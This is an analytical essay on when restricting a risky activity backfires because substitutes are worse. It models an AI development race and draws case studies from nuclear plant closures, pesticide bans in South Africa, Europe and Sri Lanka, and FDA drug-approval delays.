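The total risk is pa + (1 − p)b, where p is the chance that the restricted developer arrives first, a is the risk of catastrophe if it does, and b is the risk if its rival does. For example, if p = 0.9, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the total risk is 0.36 + 0.06, or 0.42.

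Suppose the developer slows down and uses the time to cut its own risk from 0.4 to 0.2, but becomes less likely to arrive first. If b stays the same, the slowdown reduces total risk as long as p remains above 0.45, half its original value. If the rival is much more dangerous, with b = 0.9, total risk before the slowdown is 0.45, and p has to stay above about 0.64 for the slowdown to reduce it.

The general rule is that p after the slowdown must exceed

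p × (b − a) / (b − a′)

where p and a are the values before the slowdown and a′ is the developer's own risk afterwards. The difference between b and a is the developer's safety advantage over its rival. A slowdown helps if it increases this advantage by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of arriving first. The table gives the lowest acceptable p for several outcomes, again with invented numbers and a starting point of p = 0.9 and a = 0.4.

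| Developer's own risk after slowing | Lowest acceptable p if b = 0.6 | Lowest acceptable p if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

If the developer learns nothing useful from the delay, any loss of its lead makes things worse. If the two competitors are equally dangerous at the start, the threshold falls to zero, and any improvement in the developer's own safety helps, no matter how much of its lead it loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes two equally dangerous rival countries, each running a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses. A country that pauses alone may still lose power to its rival, but that is a different harm from loss of control.

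People who disagree about b may therefore be counting different things. Some include only loss of control, while others add the danger of living under a hostile power with superhuman AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. An official who regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe in itself in effect sets b close to 1, which makes almost any loss of the lead look too dangerous to accept.

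The slowdown may also change b, the rival's risk. If the leader shared what it learned about safety and b fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the lowest acceptable p in the first example would drop from 0.45 to about 0.27. If the rival saw a chance to win and cut corners, raising b to 0.7, the lowest acceptable p would be 0.56.

Even this calculation leaves out danger that builds up before anyone finishes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both race. If the leader pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance falls to 29 percent. That result assumes the danger from both projects ends when the first one finishes. If the follower's project remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause only reduces the risk from 99 percent to 94 percent.

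Gan also tests two rules that slow the leader late in development. One caps the danger the leader may create each month, and the other makes its researchers use older models. Without a rival, the rules lower the leader's risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively. With the follower racing, they raise the total risk from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent, even though the leader still arrives first. The delays come when the models are most dangerous and let the follower catch up, so two highly dangerous projects run at once for longer. Both rules would look safe if judged only by the leader's own risk and its chance of winning. The percentages come from assumptions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their exact values.

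### What an analyst has to estimate

An estimate of leakage should exclude models that rivals had already planned to train. The estimate of relative danger has to be based on the developers who would actually take over the work. If projects move from one American company to another with similar safeguards, we learn little about k from the habits of the world's most reckless developer.

For dangers that depend on who arrives first, the analyst also needs to know how much of its lead the restricted developer would lose and how much safer it would become. The analyst then has to convert the lost months into a change in the chance of arriving first, because a developer with a long lead may be able to slow down considerably before that chance changes much.

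The protection lost to a restriction is what people would have gained from tools they received and used in time, minus the protection they can get from alternatives. The restriction's side benefits should also be discounted, since some of those improvements might have happened without it.

Rough ranges are sometimes enough. Suppose the analyst is confident that rivals are two to five times as dangerous and that at most 10 percent of the work would move to them. Leakage then returns no more than half of the removed risk, so the restriction helps unless forgone protection exceeds side benefits by at least half of the removed risk. But if leakage could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, it could return between 0.2 and 2.5 times the removed risk. In that case, better evidence about leakage would be more useful than further argument about how reckless the rivals are.

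## Nuclear closures: when the replacement is more dangerous

Governments close nuclear power plants to prevent accidents and avoid creating more radioactive waste. People still need electricity, so other power plants have to produce more. Economists have studied several closures in detail, because power companies record what each plant generates and health authorities record births and deaths. We can use their results to test the break-even condition with measured numbers instead of invented ones.

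### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* estimates how many people die for each terawatt-hour (TWh) that an energy source produces. A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | Air pollution |
| Oil | 18 | Air pollution |
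| Gas | 3 | Air pollution |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | One dam failure in China in 1975 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents, such as drownings at offshore sites |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents, such as fires during installation |

The fossil fuel figures come from a 2007 study of European power plants in *The Lancet*. Doctors can't tell which deaths a power plant caused, so researchers estimate the number from the amount of pollution and its effect on death rates. The wind and solar figures come from a database of reported accidents. For nuclear power, Our World in Data assumes that Chernobyl killed 433 people in 1986 and that Fukushima killed 2,314 in 2011. It divides the total by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors generated between 1965 and 2021.

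The fossil-fuel figures are probably too low for the world as a whole, because they are based on European plants with strict pollution controls and because newer research attributes more deaths to dirty air. Our World in Data calculates that the global rate for coal could be between 93 and 224 deaths per TWh. People disagree about how many deaths to attribute to Chernobyl, but this hardly affects the ranking. If the two nuclear accidents had killed 100 times as many people, nuclear power would be about as deadly as gas and about a ninth as deadly as coal.

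On these averages, the relative danger of coal is about 800. If forgone protection and side benefits cancel out, closing a reactor causes more deaths than it prevents once coal replaces more than about an eighth of one percent of its output. For gas, with a relative danger of about 100, the threshold is about 1 percent. If wind and solar replaced all the output, deaths would barely change, because the differences between nuclear, wind and solar are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

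### What replaced the lost power

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. To find out what replaced it, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants. The model uses conditions such as electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and transmission limits to predict how much each plant will generate (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Using data from 2010 to 2019, the economists ran the model once with the closures and once with the reactors still operating, and took the difference as the effect of the policy.

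Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths. A separate analysis, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, covers all 17 reactors Germany has closed since 2011. It estimates that keeping them open would have prevented 5,800 deaths and nearly 55,900 severe illnesses, and would have reduced the fossil fuel share of German electricity in 2023 from 47 percent to about 27 percent.

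An earlier case shows the effect on newborn babies. US regulators inspected reactors more strictly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which then ran the country's largest electric power system, shut down all five reactors at its two nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) found that the TVA's coal plants replaced the lost nuclear output one for one. The TVA had few alternatives because drought had reduced its hydropower.

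The TVA's 11 large coal plants did not increase their output equally, so Severnini could compare counties where the local plant burned much more coal with counties where it burned about the same amount as before, over the 18 months before and after the shutdown. In the counties with the largest increase, airborne particle concentrations rose from the 40s to the 50s of micrograms per cubic metre, and babies weighed about 134 grams less at birth. Severnini found no statistically significant effect where concentrations stayed below 50. The TVA might have protected some babies by moving more of the extra generation to counties with cleaner air, although one study can't establish that the lower concentrations were safe.

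The substitute was cleaner in California, where the San Onofre plant closed abruptly in 2012. Davis and Hausman found in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (2015) that gas plants within the state replaced most of San Onofre's output, at an added cost of $350 million in the first year. The journalist Vella-Starr, who interviewed Davis about the study, puts the increase in carbon dioxide at nine million tonnes. Gas causes far fewer deaths than coal, but by average death rates it is still much more dangerous than nuclear power.

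Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled what would happen if the United States closed all its reactors. They estimated that pollution from the replacement plants would kill 5,200 more people in one year (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*).

### How using less electricity killed people in Japan

Japan's reactors had all stopped by May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident. Power companies restarted old plants that burned coal, gas and oil, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. The companies had to import the fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines how the higher prices affected people's health.

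The economists compared monthly electricity spending, temperatures and deaths in 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. They had a natural experiment because each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single power company, and some companies had relied on nuclear power much more than others. By the end of 2014, prices had risen by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but only 14 percent in Okinawa, which had never used nuclear power.

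A 10 percent price increase led households to use about 3 percent less electricity. The response was clearest in winter, when most Japanese homes use electric heating. Very cold weather kills people, mainly through heart disease and strokes, and it killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the price increases. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would exceed 4,500.

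These deaths are forgone protection, because cheap electricity had kept people warm and some of them died when higher prices led them to use less. The estimate understates the harm by leaving out deaths from the additional fossil-fuel plants' pollution. However, it also attributes the whole average price increase to the closures. Prices also rose in Okinawa, and world oil prices peaked in 2012, so electricity would probably have become somewhat more expensive even if the reactors had kept running.

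Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate of 4,500 deaths with the toll of the Fukushima accident, which they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015 and a projected 130 from radiation. This comparison doesn't settle whether Japan should have stopped its reactors, because the closures could only prevent future accidents. The 4,500 deaths should instead be compared with the number of people those accidents would have killed.

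The Japanese government also asked people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) uses differences between regional savings targets to show that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context reports the paper's estimate as about 7,710 additional deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect from heat, possibly because they studied prices rather than campaigns. If *Energy Saving May Kill* is right, the government's campaigns to manage the shortage killed more people than the higher prices did. A government that closed reactors could avoid much of this harm by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioners on.

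### Why so much of the risk came back

Customers use almost as much electricity when one type of plant closes. Grid operators have to match supply with demand at every moment, so they must replace a lost reactor's output immediately. In Germany, Japan and the Tennessee Valley, fossil-fuel plants could fill the gap because they were already connected to the grid and had spare capacity. New wind farms and solar parks would have been safer, but nobody could build enough of them within months.

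Regulators also scrutinised nuclear plants much more closely than coal plants. Inspectors recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984. The particle levels that Severnini linked to lower birth weight were within the legal limit of the time, 75 micrograms per cubic metre. The TVA could therefore obey every rule on nuclear safety and air pollution while exposing more babies to harm.

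In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that many of them remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody could trace a particular illness to a particular coal plant. People were also used to the danger of coal smoke.

### The case for closing reactors

All these estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise. Jarvis and colleagues compare Germany's closures with a Germany that kept its reactors and still needed a lot of coal power. A government that closed its coal plants first and its reactors later would get a different result, because cleaner sources would have to replace the reactors. The phase-out may also have sped up the growth of renewables. Carbon Brief's *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany for first time* says Germany has to rely on them more than France or Britain does to meet its climate goals,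 because it gave up nuclear power. If the closures led to wind farms that Germany wouldn't otherwise have built, the pollution those farms prevent is a side benefit of the closures. But wind farms that Germany would have built anyway could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

Estimates in euros also depend on the value economists place on a life. At €2 million per death, 1,000 deaths a year cost €2 billion, and at €6 million they cost €6 billion. This value affects comparisons between deaths and economic costs, such as the cost of storing waste, but not direct comparisons between deaths from pollution and deaths from accidents.

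The greatest difficulty is estimating how many people future accidents would kill. The 5,800 German deaths work out at roughly 500 a year. If each serious accident killed as many people as Fukushima, Germany's reactors would have had to cause one about every five years for the closures to save lives overall. The world has had only two such accidents since 1965. If each accident killed 100,000 people, one every 200 years would be enough. But Germany had only 17 of the world's more than 400 reactors, so if the others were equally dangerous, a disaster of that size would have happened somewhere about once a decade, and none has.

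This supports Jarvis and colleagues' view that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to conclude that the phase-out was worth its cost. The evidence is weaker for even larger disasters. An accident that killed a million people would justify the closures if it happened once every 2,000 years in Germany, or about once every 85 years worldwide. The operating record is too short to rule out accidents at that rate, so the case against the closures has to rely on what engineers know about how reactors fail and how far radiation spreads.

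A single event can greatly change an energy source's death rate. Without the 1975 dam failure, which killed about 171,000 people, hydropower's rate would be 0.04, about the same as wind's. Official estimates of rare dangers can also be wrong. Two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accused the US nuclear regulator of greatly understating the chance of an accident and asked the government to shut down that plant and 15 other reactors.

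Some of the reactors that closed were probably more dangerous than average. An independent review at Sequoyah indicated that operators might not be able to shut the reactors down safely in an accident. The closure gave the TVA time for repairs before it restarted them in 1988. The benefit of the closure depends on how much those repairs reduced the risk, which Severnini's study doesn't measure.

Nuclear accidents also cause harms other than deaths. Fukushima forced many people from their homes, left land uninhabitable and required an expensive clean-up. Reactors also produce spent fuel that somebody has to store safely for a very long time, and some opponents worry about terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. These dangers are real, but few studies express them in the same units as deaths from coal smoke.

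### Germany since its last reactors closed

A slower closure gives safer sources time to grow. Germany shut down its last three reactors in April 2023, twelve years after the first closures, and coal use did not surge. *German Net Power Generation in 2024*, from the solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, reports that generation from hard coal fell by 27.6 percent in 2024 and generation from lignite, a dirtier coal, by 8.4 percent. In 2025 coal plants generated 106 TWh, the least since 1956, according to osna.fm's *Coal Power Plummets to Historic Low in Germany*. Renewables made up 55.9 percent of public electricity generation that year, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *German Public Electricity Generation in 2025*.

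The improvement was uneven. Gas use grew in 2025, and pv magazine (2026) reports that coal and gas plants together fed 3.6 percent more electricity into the grid than the year before. Germany also imported more electricity than it exported, partly because wind and hydroelectric power from Scandinavia cost less than power from its own coal and gas plants. According to SMARD, the German grid regulator's data service, nuclear power was the largest source of the imported electricity, at 22 percent. Germany therefore still uses nuclear power, which it banned at home, from reactors across the border, where an accident could still affect Germans.

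These figures refute the prediction that closing the last reactors would make Germany burn more coal than before. But coal use might have fallen faster with the reactors running, so the closures may still have done harm. If the reactors had replaced 10 of the 106 TWh of coal power in 2025, average death rates suggest the year's generation would have caused about 250 fewer deaths.

### What has to be true for the same result elsewhere

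Nuclear closures are a useful warning about another restriction if demand would stay nearly constant and a more dangerous substitute is ready to meet it. If Germans had used much less electricity without going cold, or if spare wind farms had been available in 2011, the closures would have caused far fewer deaths. Reactors are also easier to replace than many other technologies, because electricity from a coal plant works just as well in a customer's home.

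Comparing the target risk with its substitute also requires a good enough estimate of the target risk. Reactors have decades of operating data, and coal is so much deadlier on average that it would still be worse even if the count of past nuclear deaths were off by a factor of a hundred. There is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and existing estimates of its likelihood come from judgement and models. This matters most when a slowdown would reduce the risk of losing control of AI but increase a different kind of harm, such as cyberattacks.

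## Pesticide bans: worse substitutes, and bans that worked

A farmer who loses a pesticide has more options than a grid operator who loses a reactor, because the farmer can switch to another chemical, grow another crop or go without treatment. So the results of pesticide bans have varied widely. A malaria epidemic followed one ban, while a series of bans in Sri Lanka seems to have prevented tens of thousands of suicides.

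### Substitutes with unknown or different dangers

American farmers used EDB (ethylene dibromide) to kill worms in the soil, and millers used it to protect stored grain. EDB caused cancer in laboratory animals, and officials found it in groundwater. The EPA suspended its use in soil in September 1983 and on stored grain in February 1984. Whipple cites the biochemist William Havender, who objected that the leading alternatives were less studied and might be no safer. One of them, methyl bromide, later turned out to damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in the 1990s to phase it out.

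Havender's objection points to a common problem with comparing only known dangers. The more thoroughly scientists test a chemical, the more of its dangers they find, so a regulator who makes this comparison will tend to prefer whichever chemical has been tested least. But the objection doesn't show that the ban increased total risk, since nobody knew how dangerous the alternatives were.

In other cases the substitute's dangers were well known but fell on different victims. DDT is an organochlorine, one of a group of insecticides that can persist in the environment for years. It builds up in animals' fat and thins the eggshells of birds of prey, but it rarely poisons the person who sprays it. As governments restricted organochlorines, many farmers switched to organophosphates such as parathion. These break down much faster, which is better for wildlife and for people who eat the crops, but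 they attack the nervous system and can kill a farm worker who handles them. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is a risk transformation, because both the kind of harm and the victims changed.

A bad substitute isn't necessarily permanent. British growers of oilseed rape relied mainly on organophosphates and organochlorines until the late 1980s, according to *Arthropod Pest Control for UK Oilseed Rape*. After 1990 they quickly switched to pyrethroids, newer insecticides that controlled pests better and were less toxic to people. A count of the harm from a bad substitute should therefore stop when a better one replaces it.

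### DDT and malaria

The United States' 1972 ban on DDT ended nearly all use on crops within the country but allowed exports and use against disease. Those exceptions weaken the popular claim that the ban caused millions of malaria deaths in poor countries. South Africa kept spraying DDT inside houses for 24 years after the ban. Around 2006, ten countries in sub-Saharan Africa were using it this way, according to SouthAfrica.info's *WHO follows SA's lead on DDT*. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, also lets countries use DDT to control disease.

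Farmers made DDT less useful against malaria by spraying it on whole fields. The spray also hit mosquitoes that bred nearby, and the survivors passed on their resistance. This happened, for example, in the cotton districts of Central America. A ban on crop use could therefore help keep DDT effective inside houses.

A decision that South African officials made themselves provides better evidence of harm. Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues (2012) explain in *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* that two provinces, KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga, stopped spraying DDT in 1996 because residents disliked it. They replaced it with deltamethrin, a pyrethroid that had proved equally effective at the time.

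Malaria cases in KwaZulu-Natal rose from about 600 in 1991–92 to more than 30,000 in 1999–2000, according to *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa* (Duffy and Mutabingwa, 2005). One reason was the return of *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that earlier spraying had wiped out in the area. These mosquitoes were resistant to pyrethroids, but DDT killed every one that researchers tested. In March 2000 the province went back to DDT for houses of mud, reed or wood, and kept pyrethroids for painted and plastered walls, where DDT leaves an ugly residue.

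| KwaZulu-Natal | Malaria cases | Malaria deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 41,786 | 340 |
| 2010 | 380 | 5 |

Most of the improvement came quickly, with cases falling to 9,473 in 2001. But DDT was not the only cause. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) reports that the standard malaria drug was failing, curing only 11 percent of patients in a trial in 2000. In January 2001 the province introduced a combination drug that cured 99 percent. Three months earlier, a new spraying programme had begun across the border in southern Mozambique. Barnes and colleagues conclude that nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

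Neighbouring countries provide some further evidence that the insecticide mattered. Swaziland, which lies between the two provinces, had no similar rise in malaria, according to *Malaria trends in South Africa and Swaziland* (Govere, Durrheim and Kunene, 2002). *Sustaining control*, a study of the region's joint malaria programme, describes Swaziland's use of DDT in traditional houses. Mozambique replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in 1993. Resistance appeared quickly there too, and the country returned to DDT in 2005, according to *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* (Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues, 2007). The switch to pyrethroids therefore probably worsened the South African epidemic, though by an unknown amount.

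Unlike the substitutes for EDB, deltamethrin had been tested and had passed before a different mosquito arrived. DDT has the same weakness. *The feasibility of malaria elimination in South Africa* reviews studies in which the province's other malaria mosquito, *Anopheles arabiensis*, showed resistance to DDT but not to pyrethroids. A permanent ban on either insecticide would leave officials worse equipped against one of the two species.

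### What European farmers used instead of neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that seed companies often coat onto seeds. The growing plant absorbs the chemical, which reaches its pollen and nectar and can harm bees. In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids and another insecticide, fipronil. Kathage, Castañera and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of restrictions on neonicotinoid and fipronil insecticides on pest management*, surveyed growers of maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers in eight European regions. In four regions farmers switched to untreated seed because no other treatment was available. In three they bought seed treated with a pyrethroid or with a neonicotinoid that the Commission hadn't restricted.

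Many farmers also sprayed more. By 2016, British growers of oilseed rape were spraying insecticide four times as often as before, according to *Evaluating the Role of Seed Treatments in Canola/Oilseed Rape Production*, which draws partly on growers' own reports. Pyrethroid sprays can kill bees too, although farmers can reduce the danger by not spraying crops in flower. Whether bees gained overall depends on whether the extra sprays did less harm than the coated seeds had, and figures on farmers' costs don't measure that.

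Those costs are disputed. *An overview of agricultural neonicotinoid regulation*, a 2025 review, cites an average loss of 4 percent of the oilseed rape harvest, ranging from under 1 percent to 20 percent. Bayer and Syngenta, which sold the restricted chemicals, commissioned the study that produced this figure. In Sweden the restrictions had no clear effect on harvests, possibly because cold winters kill many pests and pyrethroids still work well there. Elsewhere some growers gave up the crop and imports rose, which could shift some of the risk to bees in exporting countries if farmers there still use neonicotinoids.

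### How Sri Lanka reduced suicides

In 1995 Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 deaths per 100,000 people, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. Most of those who died had swallowed pesticides, which many farming families kept at home. Over the following decades the government banned several groups of pesticides for different reasons.

| Period | What the government banned | Main reason |
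|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The last organophosphates in the World Health Organization's (WHO's) most toxic class | Deaths from self-poisoning |
| 1998 | Endosulfan, an insecticide from a less toxic class | Deaths from self-poisoning |
| 2008–2011 | Paraquat, dimethoate and fenthion, in stages | Deaths from self-poisoning |
| 2013–2016 | Four much less toxic pesticides, including the weedkiller glyphosate | Reasons unrelated to self-poisoning |
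| 2021 | Imports of all synthetic pesticides and fertilisers | Shortage of foreign currency |

The 1995 ban led farmers to switch to endosulfan, and hospitals saw an epidemic of patients with prolonged seizures, many of whom died. The government banned endosulfan three years later, and farmers moved to less toxic products. Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, report that hospitals in one province then admitted as many people with pesticide poisoning as before, but significantly fewer of them died.

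In terms of the break-even condition, the leakage rate was close to 100 percent, but the ban still saved lives because the relative danger of the substitutes was far below 1. It also mattered that many of these poisonings were impulsive. People in a crisis took what was in the house, and those who survived usually didn't kill themselves later. Less than 5 percent of people who harm themselves eventually die by suicide, according to Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025) in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*.

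By 2005 the suicide rate had roughly halved. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) examined what happened after the bans of 2008 to 2011. Between 2011 and 2015, the pesticide suicide rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1.

Knipe and colleagues estimated the effect of the bans by comparing actual deaths with a projection of the 2001 to 2010 trends. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than projected, but 394 or 645 more suicides by other methods (the paper's table and text give different figures). If the bans caused all of those extra deaths, they offset between 40 and 70 percent of the fall in pesticide suicides. In a separate calculation, total suicides were 495 lower than expected, so the bans seem to have reduced the total even under that assumption. *Emerging pesticides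 responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the overall suicide rate has fallen by 70 percent since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly through pesticide regulation.

A trend in one country is weak evidence of cause, since unemployment was falling and hospitals may have improved. But Rubbo, Tu and colleagues found nine later studies of similar bans elsewhere in Asia, and pesticide suicides fell in all of them. The evidence on total suicides is more limited, because only five of the nine studies examined them. Only one of the nine had a low risk of bias on every measure.

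South Korea's ban on paraquat in 2011 and 2012 is harder to interpret. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month before the ban to 81 afterwards. They were already declining before the ban. Allowing for that trend, the researchers estimate that the ban prevented about half of the pesticide suicides that would otherwise have occurred, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. Suicides by all methods stayed at about 1,120 a month. The researchers found no sign that the ban led people to switch methods, since the main increase in another method began three years before it. Pesticides accounted for only 22 percent of South Korean suicides before the ban, compared with about 80 percent in Sri Lanka in the mid-1990s, so even a very effective ban would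 have had less effect on the total.

### Why the harvests didn't suffer

Agronomists and the pesticide industry had warned that bans like Sri Lanka's could reduce harvests or raise food prices. The warning was reasonable, because the two insecticides the government banned in 1995 had made up 60 to 75 percent of the country's organophosphate imports a few years earlier.

Manuweera and colleagues compared Sri Lanka's yields from 1980 to 2005 with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and also examined rice and 13 vegetable crops within Sri Lanka. They found no drop in yields after the bans of 1995 and 1998. Rice became more expensive to grow, but its cost rose in line with the falling value of the currency, which made imported fuel more expensive. Manuweera worked for the government's pesticide registrar and so had a stake in the result, though the harvest figures came from national surveys.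 The study could also have missed a small loss, because yields vary a lot from year to year.

The Ministry of Agriculture had coordinated the bans and made sure farmers kept an affordable alternative for each crop and pest. Rice growers had also been using more insecticide than they needed. The government could therefore ban the most dangerous products with little loss of crop protection.

### Sri Lanka's less successful bans

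Sri Lanka ignored these lessons in its later bans. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 people treated for self-poisoning at ten hospitals. The death rate among patients who had taken pesticides was 10.9 percent before the 2008–2011 bans and 3.9 percent from 2012 to 2019. But the rate roughly doubled at the time of the next round of bans, which removed four of the less toxic products, and it averaged 4.9 percent from 2015 onwards. Some people had apparently switched to more toxic pesticides that were still on sale.

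*Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar partial reversal in national hospital data, although the death rate stayed 60 percent below its earlier peak. It also notes that suicides among Sri Lankan men have been rising since 2016, mostly by a method other than poisoning. Hospital records don't capture those deaths, so the long-term effect of the bans may be smaller than the hospital figures suggest.

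The glyphosate ban also failed to achieve its own aims. *The politics of glyphosate regulation* (Dorlach and Gunasekara, 2023) traces the ban to a local scientist's theory that the weedkiller was causing an epidemic of kidney disease. The pesticide registrar saw no evidence for the theory, but the new government bypassed the registrar's office and imposed the ban in 2015. A black market developed and weeding became more expensive. Tea planters reportedly turned to another weedkiller, and Japan rejected several shipments of tea that contained too much of it. The government exempted tea and rubber in 2018 and lifted the ban in 2022.

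In 2021 another government stopped imports of all synthetic pesticides and fertilisers with nine days' notice. This time farmers had no adequate substitute. Food production fell, prices rose during an economic crisis, and the government abandoned the ban after six months.

### What made the difference

The successful bans rested on evidence about the substitutes as well as the banned products. Sri Lankan researchers had recorded which pesticide each hospital patient had taken and whether the patient survived. They found that three products caused 75 percent of the fatal poisonings, and the government phased out those three from 2008. General toxicity ratings would have been a poorer guide. Endosulfan, for example, was in the WHO's "moderately hazardous" class, and its danger became clear only from the deaths it caused.

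The scope of a ban matters too. If it covers a single product, people can switch to a similar one with the same faults, as some European farmers did when they bought seed coated with a different neonicotinoid. If it covers a whole category, it may remove the safest options along with the worst, as Sri Lanka's 2021 ban did. The country's earlier bans, from 1995 to 2011, worked better because officials chose products by how often they killed people. An AI slowdown could fail in either way. A limit on pretraining alone would let developers pursue the same dangerous abilities through more reinforcement learning, while a limit on all large-scale computing would also hold back safety research.

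Exempting essential uses from a ban can preserve protection, but people may divert the product to other uses. DDT is relatively easy to control because government teams can spray it in houses without selling it to farmers. Paraquat, a weedkiller, was harder to control in Malaysia. *Surveillance of pesticide poisoning in an East and a West Malaysian hospital* cites research that found paraquat poisonings increased nationally after the country replaced a total ban with permission to use it on four crops, including oil palm and rubber. Exemptions for defensive uses of AI would face the same problem if the exempt models could also carry out attacks.

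Finally, officials who kept monitoring the results could correct their mistakes. South African researchers found the resistant mosquitoes in October 1999, as Samayende (2000) reported in *Mpumalanga uses DDT to swat malaria*, and KwaZulu-Natal was spraying DDT again five months later. Sri Lanka took three years to notice the problem with endosulfan and ban it. Both countries could count cases and deaths as they happened, and both could correct the policy by changing which chemical people used. A government that slowed its AI companies could lift the restriction just as quickly, but a foreign rival that had overtaken them in the meantime would keep its lead.

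## Slow drug approval: harm from what is withheld

After Japan's electricity became expensive, some people died because they heated their homes less. Drug regulation can cause this kind of harm more directly. If a regulator keeps a better heart drug off the market for three years, some patients die whom the drug would have saved, even if nobody switches to anything dangerous. Doctors and economists have argued since the early 1970s about how much harm such delays do, mainly at the FDA, which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it in the United States.

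### Two errors, and who notices them

A regulator can approve a drug that is dangerous or useless, or it can reject or delay a drug that would have helped. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. For a given set of test results, a stricter standard makes wrongful approvals rarer but wrongful rejections and delays more common. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but patients have to wait while researchers collect it.

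Approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one can both kill, but deaths from delay are harder to notice. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, points out that a harmful drug leaves identifiable victims. Newspapers can print their pictures, their families can testify before Congress, and critics can blame a particular decision. A patient who dies while a useful drug is still in testing seems to have died of the disease, and the family may never hear of the drug. Researchers can estimate the number of these patients but usually can't identify them.

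Officials learn that they are more likely to be criticised for approving a drug than for failing to approve one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals in the previous ten years that the agency hadn't tried to count them. He couldn't find any hearing in the FDA's history about a failure to approve a drug.

The preference for visible victims can also lead to too little caution. As Seidman notes, people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but much less, per life saved, on making mines safer. In that case, regulation would protect the statistical victims, so they get too little of it.

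### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. It was sold in Europe but never in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, judged the testing inadequate and held up the application. At the time, US law required companies to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked.

The drug still reached American patients as an "experimental" treatment, and doctors had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental. According to Seidman, 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets, about 20,000 patients took them, and women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

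Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. These required companies to prove that a drug was effective, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA. They also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision. Applications had already been getting longer, and this continued. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

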